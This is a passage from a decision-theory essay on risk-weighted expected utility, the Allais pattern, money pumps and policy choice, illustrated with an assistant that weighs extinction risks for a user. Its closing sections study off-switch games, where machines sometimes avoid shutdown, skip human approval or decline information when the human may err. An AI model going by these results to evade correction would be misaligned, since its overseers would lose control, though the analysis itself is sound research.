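The most cautious risk function Buchak considers is 0 for every probability below 1. Someone who uses it judges each plan only by its worst outcome, a rule called *maximin*. This is hard to defend as a way of pursuing one's ends, because improving any other outcome doesn't change how the plan is judged. C and D both have extinction as their worst outcome, so someone using maximin is indifferent between them, and would be even if D had a 99% chance of F.

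Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, finds a better version by letting r go above 1. Stretching it to some larger finite range changes nothing, just as changing the unit of utility changes nothing. But r can also rise without limit as the chance approaches certainty, as in

r(p) = −log(1 − p)

The worst outcome then has infinite weight, so a plan with a better worst outcome always ranks higher. If two plans have the same worst outcome, we can set its utility to 0 and compare the rest of the formula, which is finite. With Hugo's utilities, C scores 0.117 and D scores 0.211. Easwaran contrasts this with *leximin*, which gives reducing the chance of the worst outcome priority over everything else.

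| Rule | A or B | C or D |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | A | indifferent |
| Leximin | A | C |
| Easwaran's rule, r(p) = −log(1 − p) | A | D |

Every improvement to any outcome now counts, but the rule breaks two of Buchak's axioms, which are meant to stop any outcome from having infinite weight. Easwaran also considers functions that give infinite weight to both the worst and the best outcome. These functions can't compare a plan with the better worst case to one with the better best case, which is the comparison people most need help with.

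Easwaran's rule suits Cleo, who won't trade a certain M for any risk of extinction. Under independence, this refusal forced her to choose whichever real plan made extinction least likely. If she uses −log(1 − p) instead, all real plans have the same worst outcome, and she can weigh the risk against the possible gain. Suppose she shares Hugo's utilities, and the safest plan leads to M except for a one-in-a-million chance of extinction. She would switch to a plan that otherwise leads to F if its risk of extinction were below one in a thousand. Hugo would accept a risk of up to about 29%, and someone who averaged the same utilities would accept nearly 50%.

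## Does the Allais pattern survive when the outcomes are whole futures?

REU allows Hugo's choices by changing the rule for evaluating gambles. A defender of expected utility can instead keep its rule and describe the outcomes more fully, so that the same choices no longer violate independence. This approach, called *redescription*, seems well suited to whole futures, which already include everything the person cares about. But full descriptions also create a problem for REU, because a plan that guarantees humanity's safety still leaves much about the future uncertain.

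### Two ways of winning nothing

Suppose ticket 1 comes up in Allais's original problem. Someone who chose B and someone who chose D both win nothing, but only the first turned down a sure million. That person has much more to regret, so we might count these as two different outcomes.

Write 0′ for winning nothing after turning down a sure million. Choosing A over B now requires

0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0′)

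and choosing D over C still requires

0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1).

Both can hold if u(0′) is far enough below u(0). The choices no longer violate independence, because the two pairs now differ on ticket 1 as well as on the shared tickets.

Someone like Hugo, who assigns X, M and F utilities of 0, 1 and 2, can prefer A to B by averaging utilities only if he puts extinction after a refused guarantee below −9. It would then be worse than ordinary extinction by more than nine times the distance between extinction and safety. Regret can't explain a gap that large, because extinction would soon leave nobody to feel it. He might still think history would be worse if humanity gambled its safety away than if an asteroid struck, but hardly by that much.

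This redescription also conflicts with Hugo's other answers. He would give up a certain M for any chance of F above 71%, and losing that gamble would also mean extinction after he had refused a guarantee. Choosing B over A trades an 11% chance of M for an 11% chance of a gamble that has a 91% chance of F. If the bad outcome is the same in both cases, independence requires him to choose B, but he rejects it.

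Redescribing the risk itself works better. Suppose Hugo thinks running an avoidable risk of extinction makes any future that follows worse by 0.41, even if all goes well. B then averages 1.09 − 0.41 = 0.68, less than A's 1. He still prefers D to C, because that choice has no guaranteed outcome to give up, and his turning point for M is still 71%. Whether a risk was run is a fact about the world's history, so it can be part of a whole future.

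An assistant could check whether Hugo thinks this way by offering him a choice between M for certain and a plan with a 30% chance of F, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, and otherwise M. Someone with the fixed penalty refuses the plan, since its average of 1.3 minus the penalty of 0.41 is 0.89. Someone who follows REU values the plan at about 1.09 and accepts it. The penalty could shrink with the risk, but it would then need a different size for each plan and begin to look like the same thing as the risk function.

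### Pettigrew's redescription

In 2015 Richard Pettigrew showed how to redescribe the choices of anyone who follows REU. As Buchak explains in her reply, he pairs each outcome with the option that led to it, so that "M after choosing B" and "M after choosing A" are different outcomes. He then gives the pairs utilities whose ordinary average equals the option's REU. Here are the numbers for Hugo's option B.

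| | X | M | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| Utility in REU | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Decision weight divided by probability | 1.99 | 1.09 | 0.10 |
| New utility | 0 | 1.09 | 0.20 |

The new utilities average 0.9901, which is exactly B's score under REU. Pettigrew concludes that Hugo is maximising expected utility after all and that his choices are rational. Buchak had doubted that any such scheme could be consistent, because two outcomes with the same utility can go in either order, and each order would give them different numbers. She concedes that Pettigrew solved this by treating outcomes of equal utility together.

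Buchak's remaining objection is that the new numbers don't describe anything Hugo wants. Flourishing after B gets a far lower utility than mere safety after B, although he would be delighted if B led to flourishing. The order also depends on where we set the zero. If we write X, M and F as −1, 0 and 1, the new utilities are −1.99, 0 and 0.10, and F ranks highest again. Buchak calls the new utility "a muddle" of how much someone wants an outcome and how they weigh risks.

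Pettigrew and Buchak agree that Hugo may choose A and D. Whether to call this expected utility makes little difference to an assistant, because it needs Hugo's original utilities and risk function to calculate Pettigrew's numbers.

### Which differences may count

Some redescriptions are much more natural. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond used a case much like that of Machina's mother to object to Harsanyi's use of independence in judging what is best for a society. Suppose a government has one indivisible good and two equally deserving people, and it doesn't matter which of them gets it. Diamond thought tossing a coin was better than handing the good to the first person, because it gives the second a fair chance. But independence rules this preference out.

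The usual reply is that winning a fair toss is a different outcome from being favoured. This is surely right for whole futures, because whether people got what they have by lot or by favouritism is part of the world's history, and people care about it. So the preference for the toss gives us no reason to reject independence.

But if any difference can make two outcomes distinct, independence rules out no pattern of choices, which Buchak calls the proliferation problem. If we describe outcomes as finely as possible and put no limit on their utilities, we could attribute almost any desires and any beliefs to a person. An assistant that could explain every choice this way would learn nothing from those choices about what the person wants or believes.

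In his 1991 book *Weighing Goods*, Broome proposed that we should treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. A difference in fairness therefore counts, but not a difference in the number printed on a winning ticket. But this means we must already know which preferences are rational before we can apply independence, so the axiom alone can't show that Hugo is making a mistake.

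A person may not care about a distinction even if it is permissible. Hugo could reasonably think extinction is worse if humanity brought it on itself, but he may regard both kinds of extinction as equally bad. An assistant can ask him. If he says they are equally bad, redescribing his futures to save the axiom would attribute to him a preference he has just denied.

### Including what would have happened

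Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, develop a general form of redescription. Their outcomes include which option the person chose and what every available option would have led to. This lets a doctor, for example, treat causing a patient's death as worse than failing to prevent one. Someone might likewise think it worse for an assistant to cause extinction than to fail to prevent it.

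They apply von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem to these longer descriptions instead of to results alone. To recover ordinary expected utility, they add an axiom that what would have happened under other options is irrelevant.

Their main example is the common-ratio form of the Allais pattern, with Kahneman and Tversky's prizes of 3,000 and 4,000. They use a formula from the economist David Bell that adds a bonus when the chosen gamble pays more than the other would have, and subtracts a larger penalty when it pays less. The formula produces the pattern, but when the two gambles are independent, it does so only if missing a $4,000 prize counts as much as losing more than $10,000.

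These choices satisfy independence on the longer descriptions because the axiom no longer connects the two questions. An outcome now includes the option chosen, so the extra chance of winning nothing is no longer the same third lottery in both options. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that the choices still violate independence if we look only at what people receive.

The same approach can make circular choices coherent. In another of their examples, there are three lotteries, each with three equally likely results. The first gives 2, 4 or 9, the second gives 1, 6 or 8, and the third gives 3, 5 or 7. Someone who always picks the lottery more likely to give the higher number prefers the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. These preferences don't form a cycle under the longer descriptions, because each comparison involves a different alternative. But if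 the numbers ranked nine futures, an assistant that had to choose one of the three lotteries still wouldn't know which one the person wanted.

Koch and colleagues also consider fixing the full set of options in advance. This always gives a consistent ranking, although the order of two options may depend on a third. In either version, an assistant usually needs to know the probability that extinction under one plan would have been avoided under another. No observation can establish this, since only one plan is carried out.

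### Describing futures in more detail

If redescription doesn't capture Hugo's attitude, REU still may. But REU depends on how finely we describe the outcomes. Suppose a plan gives Hugo equal chances of X, M and F, and his utilities for them are 0, 1 and 2. With r(p) = p², the plan's REU is (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9.

Suppose an assistant lumps X and M together as "humanity doesn't flourish". On its own, an even chance of X or M has an REU of (1/2)² = 1/4. The plan hasn't changed, but it now seems to offer a two-thirds chance of 1/4 and a one-third chance of 2, which scores 1/4 + (1/3)² × 7/4 = 4/9. Lumping makes the plan's worst outcome look better but more likely, and both changes affect its score under Hugo's rule. An expected utility maximiser would score the plan at 1 either way.

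The example comes from *Risk writ large* (Thoma and Weisberg 2017), which uses bare utilities instead of futures. It matters because every description people use in practice lumps different futures together as one outcome. Savage called a decision described this way a *small-world* problem. In the *grand-world* problem, each outcome settles everything the person cares about. Buchak accepts that REU applies only to grand-world problems.

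She adds that lumping outcomes together is harmless if they are adjacent in the ranking and the lump is given the right value. X and M are adjacent, and valuing their lump at 3/8 in this plan restores the score of 5/9, but the right value changes if the chance of F changes. An assistant also couldn't value "the treaty passes" this way if the treaty might lead to either very good or very bad futures. These limits are a serious nuisance for an assistant that reasons from rough summaries, as any real one must.

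### A guarantee that leaves much open

Thoma and Weisberg then ask what happens to the Allais pattern in the grand-world problem. A person with a sure million may still fall ill, lose the money in a lawsuit, or have an unexpectedly wonderful life. They represent this uncertainty by replacing each prize with a normal distribution, or bell curve, centred on the prize's utility. Its standard deviation is 0.2, so about two thirds of the results fall within 0.2 of the centre. The utilities and the risk function are the same as Hugo's.

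| | REU with exact prizes | REU with prizes spread out |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.887 |
| B | 0.990 | 0.900 |
| C | 0.012 | −0.079 |
| D | 0.020 | −0.073 |

REU now favours B and D, as expected utility does, so the pattern disappears. When r(p) = p², a gamble's REU equals the average of the worse of two independent draws from it. Under A, both draws come from the same bell curve, and the worse one averages 0.113 below the centre. Under B, they come from the same curve only about 80% of the time, and when they come from different curves the spread hardly matters. Spreading out the prizes therefore lowers A's REU by 0.113 but B's by only 0.090, and this difference of 0.023 is larger than A's earlier lead of 0.010.

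With a standard deviation of 0.2, no risk function of the form r(p) = pˣ that Thoma and Weisberg tried gave the Allais pattern, because the preference for D over C disappeared before A overtook B. Wider curves only made B more attractive. With a standard deviation of 0.1, exponents from 2.05 to almost 2.9 gave the pattern, but Thoma and Weisberg find such certainty about how life will go incredible. Even at 0.2, a person is more than 99.9999% sure that life without the million will turn out worse than an average life with it. The exponents are also fairly extreme, since even with an exponent of 2, someone who values every dollar equally would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $299.

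They conclude that REU has trouble with the example that motivates it. If many ordinary people show the Allais pattern, it shouldn't depend on such a special combination of numbers.

### Buchak's replies

The first of Buchak's two replies is that the bell curves have the wrong shape. A million dollars protects people against the worst possibilities, so its results should bunch near the top, with a long tail of unlikely bad ones. Life without the million should have the opposite shape, with a long tail of unlikely good results. She also thinks that for most people $5 million is worth much less than twice as much as $1 million. If it is worth only 1.3 times as much and the curves are strongly lopsided, REU with r(p) = p² gives the Allais pattern for standard deviations up to 0.17. She admits that these shapes are speculative, since nobody knows how most people view such sums.

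For whole futures, whether the Allais pattern survives depends mostly on how much M can vary. Extinction hardly varies, but it makes up only 1% of B, so this barely helps A. If M and F are both normally distributed, Hugo prefers A only when the standard deviation is below about 9% of the distance from X to M. "Humanity is safe and lives decently for a very long time" could mean ten thousand years or a billion, in contented societies or stifling ones. Someone who thinks survival settles nearly everything that matters may value all of these futures within a narrow range and still choose A and D, but someone who cares a great deal about how people live once they are safe probably won't.

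Buchak's second reply is that a thought experiment defines its own outcomes. If a philosopher asks about a runaway tram and someone answers that the people on the track might hear it coming, that person hasn't accepted the question. People asked about Allais's gambles likewise treat the million as simply good. If they do, their reasoning is sound and REU captures it, though they have applied it to the wrong case if they should be thinking about everything the million might lead to.

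This reply works better for whole futures than for money. If M is a single complete future, nothing about it remains open, so there is nothing to spread out, and Hugo can consistently prefer A to B without redescription. But an assistant will never face that choice, because no plan leads to one complete future for certain. Its plans lead to wide ranges of futures, and there the reply doesn't help someone who wants to keep choosing A.

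Hugo is still cautious about risk after he loses the Allais pattern. With the same spread of 0.2, he demands about a 69% chance of F before he gives up M, compared with 71% when the futures were exact. An expected utility maximiser with his utilities demands 50%. A little uncertainty reversed his ranking of A and B because they were so close, but most choices between caution and boldness aren't that close.

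Hugo still violates independence. Offered M or a 65% chance of F with extinction otherwise, he takes M, which he values at 0.89 against 0.78 for the gamble. If each plan is combined with the same 50% chance of F, as in Grace's case, he switches to the riskier one, which he now values at 1.28 against 1.19. So Thoma and Weisberg's calculation undermines Allais's particular gambles as evidence about futures, but an assistant serving Hugo would still misjudge his preferences if it averaged his utilities.

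### Many small gambles

A separate argument suggests that ordinary caution disappears when people consider all their choices together. It starts from a bet that Samuelson reported offering a colleague, with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The colleague refused, but said he would accept a hundred such bets. The hundred bets together have an expected gain of $5,000 and less than a 0.5% chance of a loss.

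In *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, Thoma (2019) shows how REU explains his choices. Suppose he values every dollar equally and squares probabilities. The REU of one bet is then −$25, and the REU of a hundred is about $4,005. He would refuse two bets but accept three. Expected utility can't explain these choices if he would refuse a single bet at every level of wealth the series might bring him to.

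But people face small gambles all their lives, such as whether to take an unreliable train or try a new restaurant. Someone like the colleague should therefore think of each one as part of a long series and accept it. Buchak proved that as a gamble repeats without limit, its REU per repetition approaches its ordinary average. Thoma concludes that people who follow REU should treat small gambles almost exactly as expected utility maximisers do, so REU cannot justify the everyday caution it was meant to explain.

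The argument assumes that people should try to choose as they would if they considered every decision in their lives at once, and that they plan the whole series and keep to the plan. The gambles must also be numerous, small and reasonably independent. Thoma says that extending the argument from repeated bets to a mixture of different ones is partly speculative. A follower of REU could reject the first two assumptions, but then whether someone with a given risk function accepts a bet might depend on how many choices they happened to consider together. In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao similarly argues that, across a long series of moral choices, all but the most risk-averse people would want the option with the highest expected value chosen every time.

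The argument doesn't apply to extinction. After losing $100, the colleague can take the next bet, and his gains will probably make up for the loss. Humanity can't recover from extinction, and taking a 1% risk of it a hundred times gives a 63% chance that it happens. So although the argument gives an assistant a reason to go by averages when it books Hugo's trains, it doesn't justify ignoring his caution about humanity's survival.

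### Uncertainty about everything else

A second way to recover expected value doesn't need a series of choices. Tarsney (2020), in *Exceeding Expectations*, starts from the much weaker rule of never choosing a stochastically dominated option. An option is stochastically dominated if some alternative gives at least as high a chance of reaching each level of value and a higher chance of reaching at least one level. Expected utility and REU both satisfy this rule.

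Suppose an action has an even chance of saving two lives or causing one death. On its own, it doesn't dominate doing nothing, because it might make things worse. But suppose someone cares about the total value in the world and is very unsure how much there already is. For any level of total value, the action might lift the world over that level if it would otherwise have fallen up to two lives short, and might push it below if it would otherwise have been up to one life above. When the uncertainty is wide enough, the world is almost twice as likely to be in the first range as in the second. The action therefore raises the chance of reaching any given level, so it dominates doing nothing.

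In one of Tarsney's calculations, the person is 95% sure that the background value lies within a range of 1,000 lives. An action has a 50% chance of causing one death and a smaller chance, p, of saving two people. Its expected value is positive if p is above 25%. If p is above about 25.2%, the action dominates doing nothing, so even a very cautious person who respects dominance has to accept it.

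The result is much weaker for tiny chances of huge gains. If the action might save 2,000 people instead of two, its expected value is positive when its chance of success is above 0.025%, but it dominates only above about 0.3%. If someone can instead save ten people for certain, there is a chance of success below which a gamble doesn't dominate that option, however large the gain. This threshold is about one in a hundred million if the middle half of the background uncertainty covers a billion lives.

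In *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise*, Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2019) independently proved that for any two gambles with different averages, some background risk makes the one with the higher average dominant. For an even chance of winning $12 or losing $10, a background risk with a standard deviation of about $3,500 is enough to make accepting the gamble dominate declining it. Both results require a background risk that is independent of the choice, adds to its outcome, and has extreme values that are more likely than under a bell curve.

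Under those conditions, no one who respects dominance shows the Allais pattern. Suppose Hugo's numbers measure value, and the background uncertainty has the shape in Tarsney's calculation, with a sharp peak and tails that shrink exponentially. If its standard deviation is at least about 0.61 times the distance from X to M, B dominates A and D dominates C. Hugo would then have to accept a 1% risk of extinction for a 10% chance of F, whatever his risk function is.

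Whether Hugo has such a background depends on what he cares about. The uncertain value would have to lie somewhere that doesn't depend on humanity's survival, perhaps in distant civilisations, and vary by an amount comparable to everything humanity stands to lose. It would also have to be independent of the stakes. It isn't independent if Hugo is unsure how much value a conscious life has, because that uncertainty affects both humanity's future and everyone else's. If he cares only about humanity, he has no such background, because extinction would end everything he was uncertain about.

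## Arguments from sequences of choices and from free information

Hugo still violates independence when the outcomes are whole futures, but so far he has made each choice all at once. People carry out real plans in stages and learn things along the way. Critics argue that someone like Hugo will then abandon plans he has just made, pay for what he could have had for nothing, and turn down free information. An assistant that followed his preferences would do the same on his behalf.

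### The Allais gambles in two stages

A guarantees M, and B differs from it on only eleven of the 100 tickets, ten of which lead to F and one to X. So we can let Hugo find out first whether one of those eleven has come up:

- With probability 0.89, humanity reaches M and there is nothing to decide.
- With probability 0.11, the assistant must choose between
  - M for certain
  - a gamble with a 10/11 chance of F and a 1/11 chance of X.

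A plan to take M at the second stage amounts to A, and a plan to gamble amounts to B. Beforehand, Hugo values A at 1 and B at 0.9901, so he tells the assistant to take M. But if he reaches the second stage, M is still worth 1 to him and the gamble is worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, so he now wants the assistant to gamble. His utilities and risk function haven't changed. He has learned only that none of the 89 tickets came up, a possibility his plan already covered.

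The tree for C and D is the same except that the 89 tickets lead to X. In this tree, Hugo plans to gamble at the second stage and still wants to when he gets there. Someone else with the Allais pattern might prefer M for certain at that point, and would then keep to A but abandon D. The second-stage choice is the same in both trees, but the pattern requires choosing differently in each. So anyone with the pattern who considers only what can still happen will want to abandon one of the two plans.

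### Paying for nothing

Critics use a *money pump* to show how changing a plan, which isn't a loss in itself, can lead to one. A money pump is a series of offers in which someone knowingly pays for what they could have kept for free. The economist Peter Hammond used such sequences to defend independence in the 1980s.

Suppose Hugo foresees that he will want to gamble. Someone offers to lock in M now, for a fee that makes every future worse by 0.005 on his scale. If he refuses, he expects to end up with B, worth 0.9901. If he pays, he gets A minus the fee, worth 0.995, so he pays. But he could have had A for free by refusing the offer and then taking M, so paying leaves him worse off by the fee whichever ticket comes up.

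That pump depends on what Hugo would choose at the second stage. A version that goes back to the decision theorist Howard Raiffa works against anyone with the Allais pattern. A fair coin determines which pair of options the person faces. On heads they hold B and can swap it for A, and on tails they hold C and can swap it for D. They prefer A to B and D to C, so they pay a small fee to swap either way. Yet before the toss, their chances are 5% for F, 50% for M and 45% for X with or without the swaps, so swapping only loses them the fee. If they foresee this, they will pay a smaller fee at the start to rule out both swaps, although they could have declined them.

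Carlsmith imagines someone who pays a dollar to trade an apple for an orange, another to trade the orange for a pear, and a third to get the apple back. This person can claim to like it when fruit changes hands, which would make the trades consistent. But if the claim is false, it protects them only from being called irrational, and they are still three dollars poorer. Hugo can't truthfully say that he got something for his money either, because he doesn't value paying the fee.

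The argument against him rests on five premises:

1. Hugo cares enough about the difference between A and B to pay something for it.
2. At each stage he chooses what he then prefers, looking only at what can still happen.
3. He foresees his later choices and allows for them.
4. It is irrational to pay for something while knowing that one could have it for free.
5. If a person who otherwise chooses well does this, their preferences are at fault.

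The first premise follows from Hugo's scores for A and B. Dropping the third would make things worse for him, because if he didn't look ahead, he would plan on A and end up with B. His defenders therefore argue against the other premises.

### Looking ahead

Buchak thinks that Hugo can predict what his later self will do and take it into account when he chooses, without being irrational. She discusses a version of the problem from Briggs in which, before Hugo chooses, someone offers to tell him whether one of the 89 tickets has come up and also to make every future better by 0.005. If he accepts, he expects to gamble and end up with an improved B, worth 0.9951. So he turns down the offer and takes A, worth 1. Accepting the offer and then taking M would have given him an improved A, worth 1.005.

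Buchak replies that Hugo never had the improved A as an option, because he can't decide now what he will do later, and later he will gamble. Briggs objects that Hugo could take every step that leads to the improved A, so it was available even though he couldn't choose it at any single moment.

Buchak answers that this depends on what a person is. If a person is a series of selves who each make their own decisions, then today's Hugo can influence tomorrow's only as he might influence someone else, for example by offering rewards or removing options. Two people who each do their best can still reach a result that both think worse than another they could have reached, and we call this unfortunate but not irrational. If a person is a single agent who lasts over time, he should choose a whole plan and carry it out. Buchak admits that anyone who insists both on looking ahead in this way and on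 never ending up with a plan that is worse in every case must reject REU.

The comparison with two people is not entirely convincing. Two people usually fall into such traps because they want different things, whereas the earlier and later Hugo have the same utilities and risk function and differ only in what they know. The comparison is even less convincing for an assistant, because its designers can decide whether its later steps carry out its earlier plans.

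### Keeping to the plan

The philosopher Edward McClennen defended *resolute choice*, which means sticking to a plan even if one would now choose differently. If Hugo is resolute, he plans to take M, takes it when the choice comes up, and pays no one.

But at that moment he prefers the gamble by 1.65 to 1. The plan appealed to him because it completed a guarantee covering all hundred tickets, and 89 of them have now been ruled out. He might change his preferences when he makes the plan, so that he later wants M, but then he has given up the preferences he was defending. He might come to care about keeping to plans for its own sake, though it is hard to see why merely having made a plan should matter when humanity's future is at stake. He might also bind himself to the plan, but that requires an option the original problem didn't include, and it may come with a fee.

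An assistant could be resolute without any inner struggle, because engineers can build it to execute a policy. But it would then come into conflict with Hugo. When the choice comes up, he will sincerely tell it to gamble, and it will have to decide whether to follow that request or his earlier instructions. His utilities and risk function don't determine which it should follow.

Machina also rejects the second premise, but his reply doesn't require Hugo to act against his preferences. Machina thinks risks someone has already run can still matter to them. Suppose the mother with one treat tosses her coin and her daughter wins. The mother preferred the toss to giving the treat to either child outright, so if she considered only what could still happen, she would toss again. She wouldn't, because her daughter has already won. In the same way, Hugo can assess the second-stage choice as part of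 the lottery he started with, including the 89 tickets that didn't come up. Assessed that way, M still comes out higher, at 1 against 0.9901.

But the mother can redescribe her outcomes, since a treat won in a fair toss is a different outcome from one given without a toss. Hugo can't redescribe M in this way, because he doesn't think it is any better when it follows a missed chance.

He would also have to say which past risks count. With his risk function, missed chances of a good future make a difference, as the 89 tickets did, but dangers that humanity has already survived don't, because they shrink the scores of all his present options in the same proportion. An assistant following Machina's advice would need to know how likely humanity once was to reach M or F by routes that have since closed, which nobody records.

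### One policy for every contingency

Suppose an agent chooses only once, at the start, among policies that say what to do in every situation that might arise, and scores each policy by the lottery over whole futures that the policy produces. This agent can follow REU and avoid the money pump. REU never ranks a policy above one that is better in every state, so the agent won't choose a policy that pays a fee if another policy gives the same results without the fee.

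The coin example shows what such a policy is like. If the swaps are free, Hugo has four policies to choose from.

| On heads | On tails | Chance of at least M | Chance of F | Hugo's REU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | 0.555 | 0 | 0.308 |
| B | D | 0.545 | 0.10 | 0.307 |
| A | D | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.305 |
| B | C | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.305 |

Hugo chooses A over B when he faces only that choice, and D over C when he faces only the other, but a policy covering both choices shouldn't combine A and D. For the policy, he picks A and C, as Savage did after correcting himself.

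One drawback of choosing a policy for a whole future is that the assistant must take account of every branch when making each decision, including branches that can no longer happen. Even after the coin has landed tails, what the assistant should do depends on what it would have done on heads.

The result also depends on when the agent starts. Suppose two assistants serve Hugo and have the same information. His engineers switch on the first before anyone checks the tickets, and the second after learning that none of the 89 has come up. The first takes M and the second gambles. A whole future starts at the present, but to avoid the pump an assistant has to keep judging policies from the moment it first chose one.

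Some writers on AI alignment think the real problem with violating independence is that the agent has no consistent direction in which it is trying to steer the future. They accept that a careful agent could violate independence and still avoid every money pump. But they think that what an agent does at 12:01 shouldn't depend on what it could have done at 11:59, and that two machines with the same preferences and beliefs shouldn't end up working against each other. They conclude that consistent steering requires independence and therefore, if we also accept continuity, expected utility.

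They also compare plans with beliefs. If one result of an experiment would make a hypothesis more likely and the other would leave its probability unchanged, you should already think it more likely than you do. Independence seems to imply the same rule for how good a plan is. Hugo breaks this rule. He starts out preferring A, even though learning that none of the 89 tickets has come up would make B look better to him than A, and learning that one has would make them look equally good.

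This comparison assumes the point in dispute. The arithmetic of probability guarantees that today's probability is the average of the probabilities one expects to have after the experiment. But the value of a plan today is the average of its later values only if averaging is the right way to value plans, which Hugo denies. The example of the two assistants is a better objection. Each assistant follows a consistent policy, so the example doesn't show that Hugo is incoherent, but a designer who wanted them to cooperate would have to give them a common starting point, which wouldn't be necessary with expected utility.

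### Must a rational agent comply?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that alignment researchers have given too much weight to money pumps. They regard the philosopher Johan Gustafsson's money-pump argument as the most extensive. Gustafsson begins with a money pump for completeness, which he then uses to argue for the other axioms.

Elliott Thornley has pointed out that an agent that can't compare some options can avoid that first pump by never accepting an offer worse than something it has already turned down. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that a later paper by Petersen turned this into a general rule that protects agents with incomplete preferences.

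This doesn't help Hugo directly, because he can compare every pair of lotteries and the pump against him needs no argument for completeness. But Thornley's rule requires an agent to remember what it has turned down, which conflicts with the premise that only what can still happen matters. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues take this conflict as a reason to doubt the premise, and that doubt helps Hugo too. It helps him only to a limited extent, since someone can think it sensible to remember a refused offer without thinking that 89 tickets that weren't drawn should still affect a choice about extinction.

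Their other arguments are about what machines will be like. For a large class of utility functions, no feasible computation finds the choices that maximise expected utility, so even an advanced system might have to settle for an approximation or different goals. They also note that many kinds of behaviour, including doing nothing, maximise some utility function. These are good reasons not to predict that every capable AI will maximise expected utility, but weaker reasons for a designer to adopt REU, which is at least as hard to compute.

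### Turning down free information

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an expected utility maximiser never expects to lose by learning something before making a decision. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, sets out the conditions. The information must be free and leave the available options unchanged, and the agent must be certain to revise its probabilities correctly in response. The result holds because the agent can still do whatever it would have done without the information, and sometimes it will find something better. So, averaged over everything it might learn, the best choice afterwards is worth at least as much as the best choice now.

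Under REU this can fail. Suppose a plan is equally likely to make the future better by 3 or worse by 10, and switching the assistant off leaves it at 0. A free signal indicates whether the plan is good or bad, and it is right 90% of the time in either case. The assistant squares probabilities, as Hugo does.

| | Expected utility | REU |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off | 0 | 0 |
| Act without the signal | −3.5 | −6.75 |
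| Act, once a good signal has arrived | 1.7 | 0.53 |
| Plan in advance to act if the signal is good | 0.85 | −0.37 |

Once a good signal has arrived, the plan has a 90% chance of success and scores −10 + 0.9² × 13 = 0.53, so the assistant acts. Before the signal arrives, the intention to act only if it is good gives a 5% chance of −10, a 50% chance of 0 and a 45% chance of 3, which scores −10 + 0.95² × 10 + 0.45² × 3, or about −0.37. An assistant that looks ahead therefore declines the signal and switches off, and it would accept a sure loss of up to about 0.37 to avoid seeing the signal.

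The numbers change because the possible bad signal halves the probabilities of success and disaster but reduces their weights unequally. The weight on disaster falls by about half, from 0.19 to 0.0975, while the weight on success falls by three quarters, from 0.81 to 0.2025. Neth's general explanation is that such agents give special weight to the risk of misleading evidence.

The assistant prefers to avoid the signal only if the signal is right between about 88% and 93% of the time. Above that range, it would want to see the signal. Below it, the assistant would ignore even a good signal, so seeing it would do no harm. An expected utility maximiser benefits from any signal that is right more than 77% of the time.

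A resolute assistant, or one that chooses a single policy, avoids paying. It can look at the signal and leave the plan alone whatever it learns, which scores 0. But then the signal is useless to it, even though Hugo would want it to act once the good signal arrived.

Good's guarantee can also fail for expected utility maximisers. Neth explains that if a machine assigns any nonzero probability to revising its probabilities incorrectly, then in some situation maximising expected utility requires it to refuse free information. Exact revision is computationally intractable in general, so a machine that accurately represents its own limits ought to allow for such mistakes.

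### The off switch

An AI system that refuses information might also refuse to let people correct it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, used the assistance game to study when a machine has a reason to leave its off switch alone. The machine doesn't know how valuable its plan is to a human. It can carry out the plan without consulting the human, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the plan and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the machine off.

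Suppose the human knows what the plan is worth and permits it only if it does no harm. Then an expected utility maximiser can do no better than wait for the human's decision. If it thinks the plan could be either good or bad, waiting is strictly better than acting at once or dropping the plan. Neth repeats Russell's example of an assistant, Rob, who considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking immediately has an expected utility of 10. Waiting has an expected utility of 18, because Alice will approve 60% of the time and the booking is then worth 30 on average.

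Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to Good's theorem, and Neth argues that a machine following REU might therefore not defer, since it doesn't always value learning. This worry doesn't arise when the human is perfectly informed. Waiting then gives the same result as acting if the plan is good and the same result as switching off if it is bad. It is therefore at least as good as either alternative in every state, so REU ranks it at least as high. If Rob squares probabilities, booking scores about −6.7, switching off scores 0 and waiting scores 7.2.

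The human needs to be well informed as well as rational. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the machine can have information that the human lacks. Even if the human is perfectly rational, a machine that maximises expected value for both of them will sometimes avoid shutdown. Letting the two communicate never makes them worse off on average, but limited communication can make the machine defer less often.

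Once the human makes mistakes, expected utility no longer guarantees deference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which had better not show its passenger a big red off switch. They worked out an exact condition for a human who makes random errors, mostly when little is at stake. The machine's beliefs about the plan's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Its incentive to wait is then

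Δ = σ² × E[s] − |μ| × Pr(C)

where E[s] measures how strongly the human's decision responds to the plan's real value, and Pr(C) is the chance that the human overrules the machine's best guess. The machine waits when Δ is positive. Being very unsure what the human wants makes it more willing to wait, and being confident about the plan makes it less so. If it is completely certain, any chance of human error is enough to make it stop waiting. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that with an imperfectly rational human, a machine has to be uncertain if it is to leave the switch alone.

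Waiting can be only slightly better than booking at once. Neth changes Rob's range to between −10 and 90, so that Rob is 90% sure Alice will like the hotel. Booking at once is then worth 40 and waiting is worth 40.5. If Alice's answer is wrong more than about 1.2% of the time, Rob should book without asking. He might still listen to her first, but he would book whatever she said. If Rob squared probabilities, he would keep waiting until her error rate reached about 2%, because his caution would make an unsupervised booking look worse.

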